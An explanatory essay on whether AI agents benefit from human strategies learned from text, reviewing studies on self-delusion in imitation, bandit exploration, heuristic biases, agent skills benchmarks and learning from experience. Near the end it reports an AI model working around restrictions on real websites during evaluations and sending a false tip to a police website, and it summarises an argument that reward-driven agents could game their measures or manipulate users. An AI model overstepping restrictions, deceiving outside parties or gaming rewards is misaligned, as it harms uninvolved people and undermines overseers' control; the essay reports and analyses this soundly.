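Ortega and colleagues call the model's error a self-delusion and distinguish it from the ordinary problem of confounded observations. Both can occur in the treatment example. Confounding misleads a reader who concludes from the doctors' records that A would cure 90 per cent of all patients. Self-delusion occurs when a model prescribes A and then infers from its own prescription that the patient must have a mild case, because doctors give A to mild cases.

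Repeated choices can make the delusion worse. In another example, a player chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model of this expert has to choose without that knowledge. Suppose it plays the third machine and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, to a third of what they were. But an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six, and they double overall. After five losses in a row on the third machine, the model assigns an 89 per cent probability to that machine being the best, when the correct figure is 0.1 per cent.

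Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations in which the model made this mistake, and in two of them it mostly played the wrong machines. In three other simulations, the model learned only from the results of its choices, and each time it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

To avoid the delusion, a model has to separate what it did from what it saw, and it needs some idea of what the expert knew. During training, an expert can help by saying what she would have done each time the model acts. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this, because the recording no longer applies once the model does something different. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They added that the delusion matters little when the situation reveals what the expert knew. For example, a model may learn nearly as much from a note that mentions a high fever and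 laboured breathing as it would from the word "severe". They also warned that developers can end up training a model's successor on text that includes the model's own writing, which would confirm the original errors.

### The argument from an unbounded world

Su concludes, for a different reason, that language alone cannot fully teach human strategies. He argues that the real world has no limit on its possible states and actions, while text contains only a sample of descriptions. An agent that acts can therefore meet conditions and produce outcomes that nobody has written about.

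The premise is plausible, and it implies that text is incomplete, but not that general strategies are missing from it. A few pages can teach a child to add any two whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many pairs. The rule "refuel when the tank is low" applies to roads that nobody has built yet. A human life is also a finite sample of the same unbounded world, so if a finite sample could not teach a general strategy, people could not have learned theirs from experience.

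Su also observes that one way of thinking can produce sentences about many different situations, and infers that a model can learn the sentences without learning the way of thinking. That can happen, but the variety helps the learner. Someone who reads a hundred accounts of people comparing several plans before acting, in kitchens, law courts and shipyards, is more likely to recognize the common habit than someone who reads only one.

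In an unbounded world, an agent can't know every particular in advance, such as which road has flooded this morning, so it has to look. But the treatment example supports Su's conclusion better than the argument from infinity does. However many records the doctors have, they describe what happened when knowledgeable people chose a treatment, while the reader needs to know what will happen when she chooses one.

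### Other people's experiments

A defender of text can reply that much of it records actions and their results. A bug report may list a fault, three attempted repairs and the result of each. A medical paper may describe a trial that assigned patients to A or B at random, which would reveal the true rates of 55 and 70 per cent. The record of a chess game includes the loser's moves. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental results when someone else reads them.

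They also tested whether a learner could acquire the habit of experimenting in addition to the results of experiments. In their simplest environment, five variables influenced one another in a pattern that changed from episode to episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and used what it learned to make one particular variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert and took no actions of its own during training.

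The researchers had removed every pattern in which the fourth variable affected the fifth, then let the network act in systems where the fourth was the main influence on the fifth. The network experimented, found the link, and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the network learned to test only those, even in combinations that the recordings had never included.

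Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward, by changing objects and trying them. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the deciding property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then identify the third property when that one decided the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

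So a learner can acquire a strategy for experimenting without doing any experiments, and Su is wrong if he means that text cannot contain such strategies. But the conditions favoured the learner. The expert tested every relevant variable, and the recordings included every result, even when an action had changed nothing. Ordinary writers tend to leave such results out. The systems were also small, there were practically unlimited recordings, and the researchers chose Chinchilla's examples for how well they worked. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies.

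### Knowing what to do and doing it

Language models that can describe a good way to experiment do not always use it. Researchers usually test this with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. A player who settles on the best option so far may never discover a better one.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons to choose from and 50 turns, the two larger models tried only 65 per cent of the buttons on average, and the smallest tried 40 per cent. They soon settled on the best of those they had tried. When they had to answer without reasoning first, they tried about a quarter of the buttons.

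Ignorance does not fully explain this. The researchers asked the largest model to write out a standard algorithm for such problems, calculate each button's score, and act on the scores. The algorithm adds a bonus to each button's average payoff, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has rarely pressed. The model's calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model still pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent in the paper's introduction).

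Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. Both models' results improved, and the share of buttons the smallest one tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing new buttons during training helped further. These results suggest that practice can narrow the gap between knowing and doing, although the researchers had measured that gap in the largest model, which they did not train this way.

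When the researchers forced the largest model to try every button once, it almost matched the algorithm, so it could use information it would not have gathered itself. When they trained the smallest model on 32,000 of the algorithm's recorded games, with or without the algorithm's reasoning, it did about as well as the algorithm. This agrees with Lampinen's findings, since the recordings contained the full sequence of choices and results.

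The smallest model also tended to copy whatever action appeared most often in its history, even if the reward was poor. When one action appeared very often, the smallest model chose it 96 per cent of the time, and the largest 14 per cent. This resembles Ortega's self-delusion, in which a model treats its own earlier choice as evidence that the choice was good. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from learning to predict text, where repetition is a good guide to what comes next.

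Gemma 2 was a small and already dated family, but *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found similar problems in larger models. Versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 searched for gold on two planets over 100 turns. When both planets yielded gold 25 per cent of the time, the models usually picked one early and stayed there. At the least random setting, they chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. Staying on one planet does not reduce the expected amount of gold when the planets are equally good. When one planet yielded gold 75 per cent of the time, the models found gold on about 73 turns at the same setting or a slightly more random one, close to the 75 that a player who knew the better planet could expect. But they hardly ever checked the other planet again, so they would have been slow to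 notice if it had improved. They also had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

With reasoning, models draw much better conclusions, but they gain less in choosing what to look at. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons, one of which lit up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the odd button. A perfect player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. The researchers divided each player's shortfall into the part due to poor choices of what to press and the part due to poor conclusions from what the presses had shown:

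| Player | Lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and the best reasoning models had similar overall success rates, at about 61 per cent, but every model lost more than people did through its choice of buttons. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but reduced their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. The gap between models and people in button choice remained in GPT-5.

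The mistake here is nearly the opposite of the one in the ordinary bandit problems. The best way to play this game is to keep pressing the button that seems most likely to be the odd one, and the models did this less than people. Exploring more would help Gemma 2 but would make this mistake worse. The models seem to have the same difficulty as the people in the gambling experiments, who knew the right strategies but often didn't know when to use them.

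Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a family of models that other researchers had trained on a large number of records of people's choices in psychology experiments. These models performed near chance, no better than comparable models without this training, so the training had not taught them how people choose in this game.

### When the name of an option decides

Reading gives a model expectations that a simple bandit algorithm lacks. For example, a sensible farmer new to an area would try planting in a productive grassland before rocky hills or an arid desert. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested what happens when such an expectation is wrong. In the conditions below, their three options always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, so one try of each was enough to find the best. They scored each model from 0, for always taking the best option, to 1, for always taking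 the worst.

With true labels, OLMo 3.1, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.01 on the farm. Swapping the names of the best and worst fields raised its score to 0.97, and using meaningless codes such as "f4tjo5" gave 0.47. Labeling the worst field "Highest" raised the score of Qwen3, another model of the same size, from 0.03 to 0.71. Labels mostly had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose score stayed close to the 0.15 of a standard algorithm that ignores them, but misleading clothing descriptions raised it to 0.56. With ten runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the largest differences are too big to be due to chance.

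The models also explored considerably more when the payoffs were negative, even though subtracting 100 from every payoff leaves the same option best by the same amount. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from text what a good or bad score usually looks like. Warning the models that labels might mislead helped a little, and adding an instruction to explore helped more. When the labels were true, however, both additions usually made the models do worse, because they wasted turns checking what they had already guessed correctly.

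So a rule from text can be right in most of the situations people write about and still stop a model from making one easy check. Newer, stronger models may check more often than those in these studies. The result for Gemini suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, though less so when a task requires more background knowledge.

### Human errors in the training text

Text also contains people's mistakes, and models learn some of them. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 had to think of a random number and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owned. Its estimates averaged 21 books when the number was between 10 and 20, and 106 when it was between 100 and 200. People who did the same task averaged 22.5 and 80.5. Psychologists call this shift towards an irrelevant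 number anchoring.

Another famous mistake involves Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake until Suri described it in a widely read social media post. The next day it answered correctly, perhaps because its developer had fixed the mistake.

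Such a correction can be very narrow. In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) gave a later model the Linda problem with the names changed, and it answered correctly in all 100 trials. They then wrote new puzzles with the same logic, in which the model read a paragraph about a hobby and judged whether its author was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have both that occupation and the hobby. The model chose the occupation and hobby together, which cannot be more likely, in 73 per cent of trials, and in 96 per cent when they reworded the question. It changed its answer when they reminded it that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one, so it had the rule available but had not applied it to the unfamiliar puzzle.

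More recent models also respond to how a choice is worded, though some of their responses may be sensible. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, choices between safe and risky options with the same average payoff. In a story about a championship match, they chose the safest option 89 per cent of the time when the scores were level, and the riskiest 86 per cent of the time when their team was behind. Payne compares this with the human tendency to take more risks when facing losses. But the losing team was 15 points down with two minutes left, so a coach would have had little to lose by gambling.

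In a story about changing careers, the models instead became more cautious when the wording emphasised losses. When Payne gave two of the models similar choices in purely mathematical form, the effect of wording disappeared. He argues that the models absorbed human attitudes to risk from language, and mentions sayings such as "desperate times call for desperate measures". Unlike the proverbs that Simon criticised, this one includes the condition under which it applies.

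Even a habit that is good for people may not suit a model that copies it. Mukherjee and Chang distinguish shortcuts that a model uses to save effort on a demanding task from those it has absorbed from human writing. They found signs of both. In a number-guessing game, for instance, their model calculated the answer fully when it could and switched abruptly to a rule of thumb when the task became too large. Under resource rationality, a person's limited time and working memory can justify a shortcut. A model has different limits and may be able to do in a second the calculation that the person was right to skip.

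## Giving human strategies to AI agents

Su claims that the validation of a strategy carries over to an agent that receives it. Researchers can test this directly with agent skills by running the same agent on the same task with and without the skill.

### How much skills help

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how human-curated skills affect AI agents' performance on 87 tasks in eight fields, from analysing financial filings to repairing security flaws. They tested 18 configurations, each combining a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. Every configuration attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without them. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

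In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts. With a skill that told them to fit the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, they succeeded in 68.5 per cent. Hydrologists had already found that this distribution suits flood data, and fitting it is the US Geological Survey's standard method for estimating how often floods occur.

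The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Suppose skills raise the pass rate by 20 points on half of all candidate tasks and change nothing on the rest. The true average gain is 10 points, but it would be 20 on a benchmark that drops the unaffected tasks. The researchers also chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Even so, 13 of the 87 tasks went slightly worse with skills, often because the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do.

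Part of the gain may also come from scripts rather than strategy, since a skill can include finished programs for the agent to run. People may not have written everything in the skills, either. Li and colleagues screened the task instructions for machine-written text, but they do not describe screening the skills.

The researchers also had three configurations write their own skills before a fresh session attempted the task. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while the curated skills raised the same configurations' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills written for it, and in other runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the human skills contained tested knowledge that a model can't produce for itself. Some of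 the agents' skills did contain confident mistakes. In one, the agent insisted that a scanned object's measurements were in millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000, although the researchers later changed that task's checker to accept millimetres as well.

By contrast, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found that model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones on 382 workplace tasks. They put each skill's text straight into the prompt, where the model could not overlook it. GPT-5.4, for example, fully completed 42 per cent of the data science tasks without a skill, 47 per cent with a handcrafted one and 55 per cent with a model-written one. Automatically generated skills do not always help, however. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, tested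 five automatic methods of turning code and manuals into skills. Four produced worse results on average than using no skill, and the fifth was only slightly better.

### Skills in ordinary use

An agent at work often has to find a suitable skill before it can use one. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the conditions gradually more realistic. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

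| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own skills, with an order to read them | 55.4% |
| The same skills, to read if it chose | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever it found among 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| Whatever it found once the right ones were gone | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

In the most realistic condition, two weaker models did worse with the skills they found than with none. Liu and colleagues also question how general the benchmark's skills are. In one flood task, three skills together gave the method for downloading the data, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days, which is nearly a complete solution. Li and colleagues had rules against putting answers into skills, so part of the disagreement is over how specific advice can be before it counts as an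 answer.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents can pick the correct skill and still fail because of a time limit, a missing program or a rounding error. It also reports that a related skill can help even if it wasn't the intended one.

The strongest evidence against a general benefit is *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 98 public skills for software engineering and had a language model write ten tasks for each, based on what the skill claimed to teach. They ran every task with and without the skill in four configurations, which made 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed was 76.6 per cent without skills and 76.9 per cent with them. By their statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 skills and a 5 per cent threshold, up to about five could pass the test by luck, so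 some of the six may be false alarms. The two largest effects, a gain of 17.7 points and a loss of 17.0, are more convincing because each went in the same direction in all four configurations.

A skill for testing web software shows why results differ so much between agents. One configuration usually submitted its code without installing the tools needed to test it. With the skill, it installed them every time, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three configurations already installed the tools in nearly every run, so the same advice gave them no consistent benefit. In general, a skill's effect on one configuration was almost no guide to its effect on another. For 40 of the 98 skills, the observed effect changed direction when the same model ran in a different harness.

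Good advice can also be harmful in a particular job. One task told the agent to put four files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained an excellent template for such files, but the template put them in the folder where they normally belong. The agent followed the template and failed 14 of the 16 checks, whereas it passed all 16 without the skill.

These findings are compatible with the large gains in SkillsBench. Li and colleagues looked for specialised tasks that are much easier with a skill, while the agents in Han's study could already do most of what the skills taught. Evidence that a strategy works for people isn't enough to predict how much it will help an agent, because the benefit depends on what the agent would have done without it.

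An agent may also follow a strategy faithfully and gain little from it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) used about 500 skills and 1,000 tasks to score agents separately on following a skill's instructions and achieving the goal. With skills, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 59.8 to 88.0 out of 100 for following instructions, but only from 93.3 to 97.5 for achieving the goal. The researchers work for Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, and an AI model did the scoring. They acknowledge that a gain in following instructions is expected, since an agent without the skill has never seen them. That gain may still be useful to a company that wants its own conventions followed, but it isn't evidence that the conventions work.

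### Habits that feedback has to sort

Most skills are procedures for particular jobs, while Su has general habits of thought in mind. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues came closer to testing such habits in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started from similarly low scores and went through identical reinforcement learning, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

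The researchers traced the difference to four habits that human experts also have: checking results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before training. When the researchers trained Llama on 1,000 examples of these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Training it instead on meaningless text of the same length left it at 30 to 35 per cent, so the length of the examples did not cause the improvement.

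The researchers also tried examples that showed the habits but always ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after these as after correct ones. This is a problem for the idea of inherited validation, because the habits hadn't led to a right answer in any of those examples. The examples gave Llama habits to try, and the rewards in Countdown determined which ones it kept.

When Llama had seen examples of all four habits, training with rewards strengthened backtracking and checking and suppressed the other two. But when the examples paired backtracking with only one of the suppressed habits, that habit survived, so whether training suppressed a habit depended partly on what else the model could do. Training also changed how Qwen checked its work. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it simply tried one combination after another until it found the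 answer.

Starting habits matter because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that occurs. At each training step the models made four attempts at each of 256 puzzles, 1,024 in all, so a habit that appears in one attempt in 1,000 will turn up about once a step. One that appears in one attempt in a million will probably never turn up in the run's 250 steps, however useful it would have been.

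Gandhi and colleagues also had a language model count the four habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Even there, backtracking and checking were infrequent, which fits writers' tendency to leave out their failed attempts. The researchers then selected documents that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the result. Llama again caught up with Qwen. Training on a matching set of documents without the habits brought little improvement.

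These experiments involved two small models and one kind of puzzle. The original 1,000 examples came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to display the habits, so they reflected people's own problem-solving only indirectly. Still, the results suggest a more modest role for human strategies than Su gives them. Human strategies can supply behaviour that a model would rarely produce by itself, but feedback in the model's own environment is then needed to identify which behaviour is useful.

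In *SkillGym*, Ge, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to agent skills. They turned human-written skills into 2,756 practice tasks with automatic checks and had several strong models attempt them. Only 17.4 per cent of the attempts passed, and the researchers trained a smaller model on those. Without skills, the trained model solved 26.8 per cent of the SkillsBench tasks, compared with 23.3 per cent for the untrained version with skills. With skills, the trained model solved 51.5 per cent. Some of this improvement must come from copying stronger models, and only 37 per cent of the successful attempts explicitly used the skill on which the task was based. But because the method keeps only successful attempts, it doesn't assume that a human procedure works for an agent.

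### When the limits change

The resource-rational formula subtracts the cost of thinking, so the best strategy changes when that cost falls. The person choosing among bets worth up to 25 cents paid 1 cent to read each one, so her best rule was to take the first that offered about 18 cents or more. If a machine can read a bet for a hundredth of a cent, it should wait for one that offers about 24.3 cents or more, which means reading 35 bets on average. A machine that copied her rule would earn about 21.5 cents each time after costs, almost an eighth less than the 24.3 cents it could have earned.

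Differences in memory can also reverse a choice between strategies. In the sorting experiments, people often preferred selection sort because gnome sort requires the user to remember a position. A program can store that position in a single variable, so it gains nothing from selection sort's extra comparisons. But agents have limits too. In SkillsBench, skills with short or medium-length documentation raised pass rates by about 20 points. Those with the longest documentation raised them by only 0.7 points, although just five tasks had documentation that long.

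Speed creates a different problem. "Try it and see what happens" is good advice when results come in faster than a person acts. Someone who writes to one supplier a day will get an angry reply before she has repeated her mistake many times. An agent can send 10,000 messages before the first reply arrives, so the same advice is reckless for an agent working at that speed.

The number of copies of an agent also affects how well a strategy works. If a rule fails once in 10,000 uses, a person who applies it every day will see a failure about once in 27 years, and could reasonably call it safe. If 100,000 copies of an agent each apply it once a day, it will fail about ten times a day. A strategy can also stop working when many copies use it at once. A side road that takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars, is a good way to avoid a 30-minute queue on the main road, but if 2,000 agents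 all send their cars down it, the journey takes 40 minutes. But copies that pool their results can gather as many trials in a day as one person could in 274 years, though the trials will be far from independent if the copies work under the same conditions.

Finally, a strategy may be used in a different environment from the one it was developed in. Belikova and colleagues revised a skill for handling PDF documents using the experience of one profession at a time. The version for project managers improved project managers' results by 11.7 points, and the version for data scientists improved data scientists' results by 6.2. Swapping the two versions lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed data they could analyse.

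Before giving a human strategy to an agent, it helps to ask why the strategy worked. If it worked because of facts about the task, it has a good chance of transferring to an agent doing the same task. Boiling destroys botulinum toxin whoever does the boiling, and flood records have the same statistical shape whether a hydrologist or an agent analyses them. A strategy that worked because people are slow, forgetful or few in number needs a new justification.

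### Learning without human play

Go offers a clear comparison between systems that started from human strategies and systems that did not. The original AlphaGo learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described by David Silver and colleagues in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started with only the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

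The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human sequences of play. It later dropped some of them for variations that were new to people, though players had respected those sequences as much as the ones it kept. The rediscoveries are better evidence for the human sequences than centuries of imitation could be, because the program found them independently.

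Go suits this method well because its rules are exact, a computer can play a game very quickly, and there is always a clear winner. In the video game StarCraft II, a player has a vast choice of actions at every moment, and random play almost never leads to an effective strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) therefore began by imitating records of human games, and human strategies continued to guide its exploration as it improved. It eventually ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

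In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI should learn mainly from experience because useful human data is running out and imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. Imitation can also preserve people's mistakes. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They want agents to act over long periods and be rewarded for measurable results, such as a user's sleep or fitness, instead of for actions that a person judges in advance to be good. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

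In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes objects that the proposal has no safe way of choosing the rewards. An agent rewarded for a measurable sign of success may learn to produce that sign by harmful means. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could correct the reward, but a capable agent could learn to manipulate the users. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods.

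Gandhi's results suggest another reply: a system learns much faster from experience if it starts with good habits, and human text is a readily available source of them. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's view, since they accept human data as a starting point. The dispute is sharper over matters such as pensions or foreign policy, where nobody can run millions of trials and results take decades. Inherited strategies may be the only ones with any record in these areas, even if that record is weak.

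Agents have become much better at working out unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts them into small interactive games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. At its release in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup. The small models in Schmied's study, which settled on one button too early, are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

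These scores weaken the argument that agents need human strategies because they cannot find their own. But the agents may have learned their general habits of exploration from human text, so the scores do not show that they could have succeeded without it. A game is also a safe place to learn, since a wrong move harms nobody.

### Testing an embedded strategy

The basic way to test a strategy in an agent is the paired trial that the skill studies use. If y_i is the score on task *i*, the average effect over *m* tasks is

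$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(y_i^{\text{with}} - y_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

Everything except the strategy should stay the same, including the model, the harness and the starting files. Han and colleagues test whether the effect is real by assuming the strategy does nothing. Each of the ten score differences would then be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 1,024 possible combinations of signs. If the strategy improves all ten scores, only 2 of those combinations are as extreme (all positive and all negative), so luck is an unlikely explanation.

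Ten tasks are enough to detect a large, consistent effect but not a small one. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, a tester needs about 400 pairs before an average gain of 2 points is twice its standard error. Repeating each task also helps, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A third group of runs should receive irrelevant text of the same length, as in Gandhi's experiment, to test whether the strategy itself causes any gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench lacks this control.

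The tests should also include tasks that were not used to write or revise the strategy. Belikova and colleagues found that one automatic method of revising skills raised scores by 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lowered them by 2.7 on others. A method that learned from more varied experience gained only 3.7 points on its training tasks but 18.0 on others, so someone who looked only at the training tasks would have chosen the wrong method. If the strategy has to work for users in different professions, or with different models or harnesses, a tester should vary those too.

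Average scores can hide rare disasters, and by the rule of three even 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent. Unlike the cook, a tester of agents can create the danger deliberately. Suppose a misleading file appears in one job in 10,000, and an agent that trusts it will delete a customer's records. Waiting for the file to appear would take far too long, but the tester can plant it in 300 simulated jobs. If the agent handles all 300 safely, its failure rate on such files is probably below 1 per cent, which would put the risk from this danger below one in a million jobs. The calculation holds only if the planted files resemble the real ones, and it does not cover dangers that nobody thought of.

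A simulation can leave out the conditions that matter, so testers are tempted to test in the real world. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune* reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

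Finding a way around an obstacle is often an admirable strategy in people, who usually know which obstacles are accidental and which are deliberate. An agent that learns the strategy without learning to tell them apart can do harm while its developers are still testing whether the strategy works. That harm may fall on people who had no part in the test, as it did on the Philadelphia police.

Cutting off the internet prevents such harm, but it also removes the surprises that a live test is meant to reveal. Testers can recover some of them by copying real websites into a closed system, or by letting an agent read live pages while a filter intercepts and logs anything it tries to send, such as a false police tip. Once an agent has to act on real sites, its developers can start with actions they can undo and require a person's approval for the rest.
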